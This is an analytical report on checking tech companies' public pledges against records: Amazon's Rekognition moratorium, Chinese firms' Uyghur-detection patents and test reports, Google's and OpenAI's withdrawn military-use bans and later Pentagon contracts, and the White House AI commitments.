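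Amazon's contract terms are narrower than its announcement, which referred simply to "police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology". Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports, from archived copies, that the terms did not mention the pause as of 24 June 2020. Two days later they included it, but only for criminal investigations.

The limit was still in the terms in May 2026, when Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, last updated them. The pause covers Rekognition's "face comparison feature" when "police departments" use it "in connection with criminal investigations", with an exception for missing persons. A use that falls outside any one of these limits is permitted. AWS also requires "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use Rekognition for criminal investigations to tell the public how they use face recognition, and it links to an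 FBI statement as an example. This suggests that Amazon expects some law enforcement agencies to fall outside the pause, though it does not show that the FBI uses Rekognition to compare faces.

### Rekognition in the Justice Department's inventory

Since 2020, American federal agencies have had to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. In January 2024, *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, published by the news site FedScoop, reported a new entry in the Justice Department's inventory called "Amazon Rekognition - AWS - Project Tyr". The department wrote that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of adapting Rekognition to find items containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". An earlier version of the inventory did not include the project, and it is unclear when the department added it.

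Amazon replied a day after the story appeared that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". It pointed out that Rekognition has many features that do not involve faces, and said that nothing in the entry indicated a violation. Amazon is right about the entry, because customers need separate permissions to detect objects and to detect faces, so the FBI could search for guns without being able to analyse faces. But neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI had access to the face features, and the entry would probably look the same if it did.

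A later entry, in the department's 2025 inventory, is harder for Amazon to dismiss because it involves one-to-many face matching by a law enforcement agency. The US Marshals Service, which holds federal prisoners, reported that it was considering using Rekognition to index the faces in its prisoner records and search them for each new prisoner, to avoid creating duplicate records. AWS did not comment on whether this would break the pause, according to FedScoop's 2026 article *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*.

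| Limit in Amazon's terms | FBI's Project Tyr | US Marshals' prisoner records |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison feature | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Police department | Doubtful, since the FBI is a federal agency | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Criminal investigation | Probably, though the entry does not say so | Probably not, since the aim is to avoid duplicates |

Neither entry shows a broken pledge, and the Marshals' plan looks like another loophole. Amazon could remove much of the doubt by saying whether "police departments" includes federal agencies. Microsoft, which made a similar promise in June 2020, is clearer. By 2023 its website prohibited use of its face service "by or for state or local police in the US", which does not cover federal agencies.

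### What the inventories catch and miss

Inventories are useful because the buyer writes them and has to name both the product and its purpose. A contract notice may show only that an agency buys cloud services from Amazon, which sells many besides Rekognition. In 2024 a man in a legal dispute with Amazon alleged that British police were running Rekognition on their mugshots. AWS denied breaching its pause. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* noted that his unverified documents seemed to assume that any contract with AWS was a contract for Rekognition. An inventory entry avoids that mistake and can also give early warning, since both Rekognition entries described projects that were not yet in use.

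The main weakness of these lists is that agencies leave uses out. In 2022 the Justice Department's list filled one page and included a single FBI use, a system for sorting tips about crimes. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) criticised such thin lists and recommended narrowing the exception for sensitive law enforcement uses. The 2023 list, which included Project Tyr, had 15 entries. The 2024 list had 241, according to the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory*, and the 2025 list had 315.

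Much of that growth must reflect better reporting rather than new technology. The 2023 list includes an FBI tool that recognises objects in images and video, which the department dates to June 2014, but the 2022 list left it out. A new entry is therefore weak evidence that an agency has just started using a tool, and a missing entry is even weaker evidence that the agency doesn't use it. The department still withholds some information, and it merges entries when several of its branches use the same commercial tool for the same purpose.

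A more basic limitation in using the inventories to check Amazon's promise is that they cover only federal agencies, which the pause may not apply to. They contain almost no information about city and county police, which make up most American police departments and which the pause plainly applies to.

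## Huawei, Megvii and patents for recognising ethnicity

Huawei, China's biggest technology company, and Megvii, one of the country's largest face recognition companies, wrote the records discussed here themselves, whereas government agencies wrote most of those about IBM and Amazon. In December 2020 and January 2021, IPVM, an American research group that covers video surveillance, published a test report and several patent applications that mentioned recognising Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who live mainly in Xinjiang, in western China. The United Nations estimated that China had detained more than a million Muslims there, many of them Uyghurs, according to Asher-Schapiro's *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. China denies abuse and says that its camps provide vocational training.

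### What the companies said

The companies made their clearest statements only after IPVM published its findings. In December 2020 Huawei told IPVM that "we do not develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group". The next month Megvii said that it "has not developed and will not develop or sell racial- or ethnic-labelling solutions", as BBC News reported in *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*. The online retailer Alibaba and the search company Baidu said they would not let anyone use their technology to target ethnic groups.

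Megvii's statement combines a claim about the past ("has not developed") with a pledge ("will not develop or sell"). An older document can contradict the claim, but only something Megvii did after January 2021 could break the pledge.

Earlier commitments were vaguer. Megvii and SenseTime, a rival face recognition company, dated their codes of AI ethics to mid-2019. When Megvii tried to go public that year, it named an executive of the French company Schneider Electric as a member of its AI ethics committee. He told IPVM that he had declined the invitation.

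### The test report

IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a test of whether Megvii's face recognition software would run on Huawei's cameras, servers, storage and cloud platform. The test report is dated 8 January 2018. Huawei marked it confidential but left it on its European website, where IPVM found it through a Google search almost three years later. The report lists dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's system, including a "Uyghur alert", which passed. The software also passed on "ethnicity", under a separate heading for analysing a face's attributes.

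Harwell and Dou (2020) report in *Huawei reportedly tested facial recognition software that could identify minorities* that both companies acknowledged the document was real. Huawei deleted it soon after IPVM asked for comment.

A pass in this kind of test means that the function ran on Huawei's equipment, but it does not show how often the software mistook other people for Uyghurs. The document also mentions no customer. Huawei and Megvii later announced three surveillance systems for sale, but ID Tech Wire could not tell how these related to the one tested.

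### What a patent application commits a company to

A month later, IPVM published the patent applications. Huawei had filed one in July 2018 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. Megvii filed in June 2019 and SenseTime in July 2019.

The description in a patent application explains the invention in enough detail for a specialist to carry it out, and usually gives examples. The claims define what the applicant wants the exclusive right to do. In China, as in most countries, the claims set the limits of the legal protection, and the description helps to interpret them. The applicant does not have to make anything that the application describes or claims.

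Patent lawyers list so many possible uses partly because applicants cannot add new matter later. Huawei's application contains a list of this kind. It describes a method for recognising the features of pedestrians in different postures, such as sitting or standing. It says that these features "can be" gender, age or race, gives "Han, Uyghur" as examples of race (the Han are China's majority), and ends the list with "etc.", according to ProPrivacy's *Huawei and other Chinese tech firms filed patents for AI tech*. The method would work in the same way without the word "Uyghur". A patent claim for a method of recognising Uyghurs would be better evidence that a company was interested in that function, though still not evidence of a working product.

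Chinese companies have had financial reasons, besides commercial ones, to patent things they never build. For years local governments subsidised applications, and patents help a company qualify for a lower tax rate. This is another reason for the caution Reuters urged about China's military patents.

Patent offices usually wait 18 months before publishing an application because an inventor who files in one country has 12 months to file in others and keep the original date, and the offices then need time to prepare the documents. The delay also lets applicants withdraw an application while it is still secret. On the usual timetable, Huawei's application would have become public around January 2020 and Megvii's around December 2020, although a Chinese applicant can ask for earlier publication. Huawei's had therefore probably been public for about a year before IPVM drew attention to it.

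### Why the test report is stronger evidence

Passing a test for Uyghur alerts is stronger evidence of development than a mention of Uyghurs in a patent application, because software can pass only if somebody has built the alerts. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), a report by an IPVM director for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, explains that ethnicity detection is not a by-product of face recognition. A developer needs a separate collection of thousands of Uyghur faces, which probably takes thousands of hours to assemble and label.

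Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of companies selling face recognition to Chinese police have built a Uyghur detector, and that 40% of those companies and 20% of the others mention Uyghurs in a patent application. The likelihood ratio is 2, so finding such an application raises the probability that a company has a detector from 30% to 46%. A leaked test report showing that the detector passed might exist for 2% of companies with a detector and, because of forgeries and clerical errors, for 0.05% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is then 40, so finding such a report raises the probability from 30% to 94%. Finding no leaked report would barely lower the probability, because 98% of companies with a detector would never leak one.

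Healy's report also covers software guides and product pages that companies had left on their own websites. The table compares these with the patent applications for nine companies.

| Company | Patent application in Healy's report | Test or product document |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2018, race as Han or Uyghur | Megvii's alert passed a test on its equipment |
| Megvii | 2019, five categories including Uyghur | Uyghur alert passed the same test |
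| SenseTime | 2019, the same five categories | None |
| SensingTech | 2019, Uyghurs as one of two categories | None |
| Baidu | 2019, ethnicity without naming a group | None |
| Alibaba | 2016, ethnicity without naming a group | Programmers' guide with the attribute "Is [the face] Uyghur?" |
| Hikvision | None | Product page for a camera that recognised Uyghurs |
| Dahua | None | Police software with "real-time Uyghur warnings" |
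| Tiandy | None | Software kit with "the Uyghurs" as a possible result for race |

IPVM looked for companies that mentioned Uyghurs, so the table can't show how common such products were in the industry. It does show that patents were a poor guide to which companies had them. A patent search alone would have missed Hikvision and Dahua, the world's two largest makers of surveillance equipment. Alibaba's patent application was among the mildest, but its guide offered the function that the application did not name.

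Megvii and SenseTime used the same five categories: Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown. The two companies are unlikely to have invented such an odd list separately, so they may have copied it from a shared source, such as a customer's specification. If so, their patent applications are better evidence of what the police wanted than of what either company had built.

There is direct evidence of that demand. A 2017 draft of a Ministry of Public Security standard listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions of face recognition systems. The ministry never published the draft, but a related standard issued that year specified "ethnicity" without naming a group. Healy found tenders that named Uyghurs in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, all outside Xinjiang. Context's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* reports that surveillance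 companies, including Hikvision and Uniview, helped to write standards of this kind. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that any company selling video surveillance to the Chinese police would have to meet their requirement for ethnicity detection. If Wang is right, selling to the police was stronger evidence that a company offered ethnicity detection than the wording of a patent.

### The companies' replies

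Huawei called the report "simply a test" that had "not seen real-world application", and said that it had supplied only "general-purpose products". The report supports part of this defence, since the face recognition software was Megvii's. But Huawei gave no evidence that nobody had used the system. IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain, and published no answer. Within days the Washington Post reported, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that other Huawei products had also been promoted as able to identify ethnicity.

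Huawei said of the patent that identifying race "was never part of the research-and-development project" and that it would ask the patent office for permission to delete the reference. This explanation is plausible, because the invention concerns posture. The proposed deletion doesn't show whether Huawei built the function, since an embarrassed company would want the reference removed in either case. An amendment doesn't erase the version the office has already published, so investigators should look up the original.

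The application is harder to reconcile with another statement, made in December by Huawei's French branch, that the company did not develop algorithms "in the field of facial recognition". Six months after the test with Megvii, Huawei had applied for a patent on algorithms that recognise people's attributes in street images. Recognising a pedestrian's features is not quite the same as recognising a face, so the statement may be literally true, but it gave a misleading picture of Huawei's research.

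Megvii agreed to withdraw one application, which it described as a way to correct labels that other people had attached to photographs. Software could do that without judging ethnicity, for example by grouping pictures of the same person and applying the most common label. The application also described a connection to police face recognition systems, so even on Megvii's account the invention could have helped police search a database that recorded ethnicity. Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed* reports that Megvii said it had written another of its applications before its ethics code. The timing is a fair defence against a charge of breaking the code, but it does not show whether Megvii had built the function.

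Megvii's reply to the test report was much weaker. The company said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and would not discuss the document on the record. The alert could in theory have relied on a police list of Uyghur individuals, but the software also reported ethnicity as a facial attribute, which suggests that it inferred ethnicity from appearance. Megvii's claim that it "has not developed" ethnic labelling is therefore probably false, unless "solutions" means only complete products and not functions within them. There is no comparable evidence that Megvii broke its promise about the future.

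SenseTime called its reference to Uyghurs "regrettable" and said the application predated its ethics code. The company began work on the code in mid-2019 and filed the application that July, so the two were at most a few months apart. Baidu replied that the notes in a patent application are examples to explain the technology and do not represent "the expected implementation of the invention". That describes patents well and fits Baidu's case, since its application named no ethnic group and Healy found no product. Alibaba said it had "never intended" its technology to target ethnic groups, which is hard to reconcile with its programmers' guide.

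### Sanctions and later sales

In October 2019, before IPVM's reporting, the United States put Megvii and seven other companies on a trade blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs. Megvii objected that Xinjiang had provided only about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Low revenue from Xinjiang does not fully rebut the charge, because police elsewhere in China were also asking for Uyghur detection.

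In December 2021 the US Treasury Department barred Americans from investing in SenseTime and, six days later, in Megvii. In SenseTime's case it cited patent applications that it said highlighted an ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. One application describes a search for a bearded Uyghur in sunglasses, but only as an example, which does not show that the software could carry out the search. The department may have had better evidence that it did not publish.

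In the best documented case of a company saying it had stopped, Hikvision claimed in July 2022 that it no longer fitted its cameras with software that could identify ethnic minorities, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). IPVM then obtained a contract dated December 2022 for 210 Hikvision cameras and Hikvision analysis software. It required the system to sort people into "unknown", "non-minority" or "Uyghur", according to Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*. The signed 85-page contract was worth $6 million, and the buyer was in Chengmai County, in the southern island province of Hainan, according to Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance*.

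A signed contract is much better evidence of a sale than a patent, though it does not show that anyone delivered the function or used it. The innocent explanation is that the buyer or an installer copied the categories from an old specification after Hikvision had removed the feature. Hikvision could have tested that explanation by publishing a list of the current software's functions.

It is unclear whether companies still sell Uyghur detection in 2026. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS study of four regions including Xinjiang, found that Chinese police were buying AI-enabled biometric technology and that Hikvision and Uniview remained major manufacturers despite American sanctions. The study drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms and flagged any contract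 that contained at least two, because one term alone might appear in an order for school computers. It flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of them with police bureaus as the buyers, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). C4ADS warned that the authorities may not publish the most sensitive contracts.

Kondi's summary does not mention ethnicity recognition, and terms such as "facial recognition" and "biometrics" would match ordinary police camera systems as well as those that single out Uyghurs. Since 2019, IPVM's reports have also given buyers and sellers a reason to leave the word "Uyghur" out of public notices. The Hainan contract appears to be the latest published sale that mentions ethnicity recognition. Finding a newer one would probably require reading full contracts and their technical specifications, which Chinese authorities publish less often than award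 notices.

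## Google, OpenAI and the promises on military use

IBM and Amazon say they still stand by their promises on face recognition. But Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each ruled out certain military uses of their AI and later deleted the ban, so the contracts they signed afterwards did not break it. The public record can still help show whether each company kept its pledge while it was in force, and whether outsiders could have seen the withdrawal coming. American contract databases helped little with either question, partly because they often leave out the company whose technology the government is buying.

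### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

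In the principles, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google added that it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

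A Pentagon contract alone was therefore not evidence of a breach. An outsider also had to know the technology's main purpose, which people could dispute. Software that analyses images for many purposes, including choosing targets, might not count as a weapon under this wording.

Google seems to have applied its AI principles. It left Maven and dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying in part that the work might conflict with those principles. But it also lacked some of the required government certifications, and Poulson (2020), in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, suspected that Google mostly wanted to avoid an embarrassing defeat.

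### Contracts under other companies' names

Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, resigned in 2018 over the company's work on a search engine for China, according to Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar*. He now runs Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that studies government contracts. In 2020 he analysed four and a half years of awards in the Federal Procurement Data System, the US government's contract database.

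The database lists the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government and may buy from others to fulfil the order. For Google's work on Maven, the prime contractor was ECS Federal, so anyone who looked up Google as a supplier could have missed the work that started the protests. Poulson instead searched award descriptions for words such as "google", "azure" and "govcloud". He read the results, discarded irrelevant ones, estimated how much of the money went to the technology company, and added that amount to the company's direct contracts.

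This turned up 384 awards for Google, many of them through resellers such as the Daston Corporation and DLT Solutions. There were 477 for Amazon and 6,860 for Microsoft, though a few of the awards only mentioned the company. Google had sold to 7 of the 26 agencies and groups of agencies that Poulson studied if only direct contracts are counted, and to 18 if sales through intermediaries are included.

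Some of this business was mundane, such as the office software that made Google one of the FBI's 500 largest suppliers. Poulson concluded that Google was supporting the Pentagon's cloud computing and cybersecurity while avoiding direct contributions to weapons. This was roughly what Google had promised, although the subcontracts contradicted the popular belief that it had stopped working with the military.

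Poulson's method works only if the official who described the purchase named the product. Defense Department awards can also appear in the data 90 days late, and the listed amounts can reveal very little about a contract's size. When Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, the database listed the contract with an obligated value of zero and a potential value of $10 billion. The largest deals may be missing altogether, because many of those known to exist are classified and withheld from public databases, according to Gonzalez's study for Brown University's Costs of War project. Tech Inquiry later estimated that American military and intelligence agencies awarded Google's parent company, Alphabet, $4.3 billion between 2018 and 2022, according to Costs of War. Google's list was in force for most of that time, but the total does not show what the agencies did with the technology.

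When a government buys general cloud services, the public may know the supplier but not how the services are used. In 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to its ministries and defence establishment. Google said the contract was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But a cloud customer buys storage, computing capacity and standard software, and decides later what to run on them. The award would look the same whether an army used the service for its payroll or to sort surveillance photographs. In April 2024 Time magazine reported on a draft contract that showed Israel's defence ministry was a Google Cloud customer, but not what the ministry was using the service for.

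### OpenAI's ban and Microsoft's customers

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed the second phrase without announcing it, and The Intercept reported the change two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new policy still forbade customers to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer banned military use in general, so a military could presumably use ChatGPT for paperwork or logistics.

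The old ban was a rule for OpenAI's customers, so its effect depended on OpenAI enforcing it. In 2023, OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon.

The ban also had a large gap, because Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, resold its models through its own cloud service, Azure. The Pentagon experimented with that version in 2023, while OpenAI's ban was in force, according to unnamed sources in a Wired report summarised by Gizmodo. Microsoft confirmed that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government that year, under Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft had also pitched OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to the Pentagon when OpenAI's policy apparently prohibited its use there. OpenAI told The Intercept (2024) that it had no part in the pitch and no evidence that anyone had used its models that way.

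If Wired's sources are right, OpenAI's models were diverted to the Pentagon through Microsoft, which sold them under different rules. A contract record would show at most that the Pentagon had bought Azure. Fortune (2024) noticed the same difficulty after OpenAI dropped the ban. GPT-4 was central to a partnership in which Microsoft and the data-analysis firm Palantir offered AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. But OpenAI was not named as a contractor on a group of defence contracts worth $4 million to $60 million each, and any work it did on them could have been hidden behind the companies that were named.

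### Dating a change of wording

Archived web pages are a better record of what a company has promised than contract records are. The best-known archive, the Wayback Machine, saves copies of public pages at irregular intervals, so a change in wording can be dated to the period between the last copy with the old text and the first with the new text. GigaLaw's *Google Drops Pledge Against Using AI for Weapons Development, Surveillance* used an archived copy to show what Google had removed, and Love, Solon and Alba (2025) worked from screenshots for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. The Decoder printed OpenAI's old and new policies side by side.

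Google's list was still online on 30 January 2025, as Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. It was gone by 4 February, when the company published a blog post about its new principles. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Google's chief executive had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing may be suggestive, but an archive can show when the list was removed, not why.

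Comparing versions can also reveal smaller changes. In its 2018 blog post, Google promised in general terms to adapt its approach as it learned. An older, undated edition of Google's *AI Principles* follows the forbidden uses with a more specific warning that "this list may evolve". The later edition has no list, and Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight" and other safeguards to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, found that wording still in place on 24 September 2026.

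### Whether the records gave advance notice

Most of the evidence about the two companies either appeared after the withdrawal or concerned work that the pledge allowed.

| Evidence | When the public learned of it | Timing | Did the pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's sales through resellers | July 2020 | More than four years before Google deleted its list | Apparently not |
| Project Nimbus | 2021 | Almost four years before | Unclear, since the uses are not public |
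| Google's Pentagon contract for AI prototypes | July 2025 | Five months after | No longer in force |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity work with DARPA | August 2023 | Five months before OpenAI dropped its ban | Unclear, according to OpenAI |
| Microsoft's DALL-E pitch | April 2024 | Three months after | Apparently yes |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract for AI prototypes | June 2025 | Seventeen months after | No longer in force |

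The best warning of the policy change came in August 2023, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, named OpenAI as a partner in a contest to build AI tools that find and fix software flaws. A reader who compared that announcement with OpenAI's policy could have seen that one of them might have to change. OpenAI later told Army Technology that it changed the policy because it had not been clear whether the word "military" ruled out such work. But the announcement did not show how far OpenAI would loosen the policy, since an exception for cybersecurity would have solved the problem.

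Google's sales showed that it wanted government business, which gave it a motive to loosen its rules. But they gave no comparable warning, because Google could have sold the same services for another decade without changing its list.

### What the companies agreed to next

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a $200 million contract for AI prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains", as Dawn reported. Google, Anthropic and xAI received similar contracts the next month. Outsiders learned little about the terms until The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of them. Besides selling software, the companies had agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and join its tabletop exercises, and Google had agreed to brief it on how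 adversaries use AI.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed an amendment that extended its work to classified networks, and it published part of the wording the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines", under which the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit.

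The published clauses are looser than OpenAI's red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The second clause does not forbid the use if none of these requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not rule them out. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about mass surveillance misleading at best. On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording that prohibits the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

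Besides the contract, OpenAI points to how the models are deployed. It argues that they run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, so nobody can install them in a drone, and that its cleared staff take part in the work. It also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Among the published provisions on weapons, however, only the reference to the Pentagon's directive carries a date. Running the models in the cloud is probably a stronger barrier than the contract's wording, but it does not stop a model from recommending targets to a person. Outsiders also cannot check the safeguards, and the Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section when it released the February amendment.

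Even released contracts can be hard to interpret. In one document, the Pentagon sought OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was one but later said it was not the final version. The Pentagon said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the text appeared to be an earlier draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the corresponding passage in the February version is blacked out. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but until the Pentagon releases the final text, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

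In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in secret work for any lawful military purpose except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to a Kyodo report that Sina reposted as *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). The detailed terms were not published. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with companies including Google and OpenAI, DW reported. It left out Anthropic, which had refused to proceed without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" over the dispute, but a federal judge overturned the label in August.

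Some Google employees objected again, as they had in 2018, but this time the company did not give way. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts how Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, argued against the deal internally and then left. The DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Turner also reports that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". The principles have changed since the 2018 list, though his claim may be true of the text adopted in February 2025.

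### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

In *Responsible AI*, the post that accompanied the 2025 change, Google gave two main reasons for it. It argued that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. It also argued that the field had changed since 2018, as billions of people now used AI and governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. The post did not mention weapons or the deleted list.

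The second reason explains why Google might have wanted to rewrite its principles, but not why it dropped the ban on weapons. The ban defined weapons by their main purpose, so Google could have kept it and still sold general-purpose AI to everyone, including armies. The first reason is more relevant, because a company that thinks democracies need better weapons has a good reason to stop refusing to build them, and many people would agree with it.

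OpenAI first described its new policy as clearer and easier to read, then added that it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". By 2026 it was openly arguing that the American military needed strong AI models because its potential adversaries were adopting them. Clarity is the weakest of these reasons, because "military and warfare" was one of the clearest phrases in the old policy, and OpenAI could have listed the defence work it considered acceptable, as Google did in 2018.

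In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, accused Google of breaking its promise and replacing it with vague language. "Breaking" goes too far if it means that Google did forbidden work while the list was in force, which the public record does not show. The critics' stronger argument is that a pledge gives no assurance if the company can revoke it without notice, as Google and OpenAI could each do by editing a web page. People rely on such a promise mainly as a guide to what the company will do. Employees may join a company because of it, and governments may see less need to legislate.

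The pledges still had some value. Google probably lost some business over several years because of its pledge, and removing the pledge showed outsiders that the company's intentions had changed. But outsiders had no advance warning. If either company had promised a year's notice before withdrawing its pledge, legislators, customers and staff would have had time to respond, and signing a forbidden contract during that year would have clearly broken the pledge.

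Changes to the newer limits will be harder to track than changes to the old ones. In 2025 anyone could compare two versions of Google's principles and see what had been removed. The company's 2026 responsibility report still refers readers to those principles, which no longer rule out any particular weapon. The bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance that Google reportedly accepted in April are in an agreement with the Pentagon on classified work. If the two sides amended it, no archive would have the old text.

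## What frontier AI developers promised from 2023 on, and what outsiders could check

Companies that build the most capable AI models have also promised, mostly since 2023, to test those models, publish the results, write down which risks they would not accept and set aside computing capacity for safety research. An outsider can check a promise to publish by looking for the document, but promised work inside the company leaves few public traces.

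### Musk's signature and the Nevada filing

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk signed the letter. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that he had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, with himself as sole director. The company, now known as xAI, makes the Grok models.

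The registration came to light only on 14 April, when eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* and others pointed out that it preceded Musk's signature. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that Musk was assembling AI researchers and engineers and seeking money from investors in SpaceX and Tesla, according to Silicon Republic. Musk had already hired researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and there were reports of an order for 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. According to TechPowerUp's *Elon Musk AI-Powered Empire Expands Again, X.AI Startup Incorporated in Nevada* (2023), the chips would probably run a chatbot for Twitter, which Musk also owned.

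The filing gives an exact date, but registering a company costs little and shows almost nothing about what it will do. The chips could have been for either business. The hiring was the strongest sign, because few people recruit from a leading AI laboratory unless they mean to build models, but the reports of it came from people who talked to journalists. A new company can approach a few well-known researchers privately, so a search of job advertisements could easily have missed xAI at this stage.

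Musk has a good defence against the charge that he broke his word. The signatories asked all laboratories to pause together and did not promise to stop alone if the others continued, and the others did continue. xAI could probably have observed the pause while hiring staff and buying chips, because a company with no model was unlikely to train one more powerful than GPT-4 within six months. The stronger criticism is about his candour. He was asking his future competitors to stop, and a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up, so readers of the letter had good reason to want to know about X.AI. The filing doesn't show why he signed. He may have sincerely wanted a pause and also wanted to compete if nobody agreed to one.

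### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their own models for dangerous behaviour, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments.

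Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. They accepted only documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. A company scored zero on any question for which they found no adequate evidence. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

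The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The results for particular promises are more informative than the totals.

| Promise | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Help users identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average | Eight companies made no such models and scored anyway; the other eight averaged 84% |
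| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies | Companies have a commercial reason to do this |
| Join a forum for sharing information | All 16 companies | Membership of one government consortium was enough |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 companies | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |

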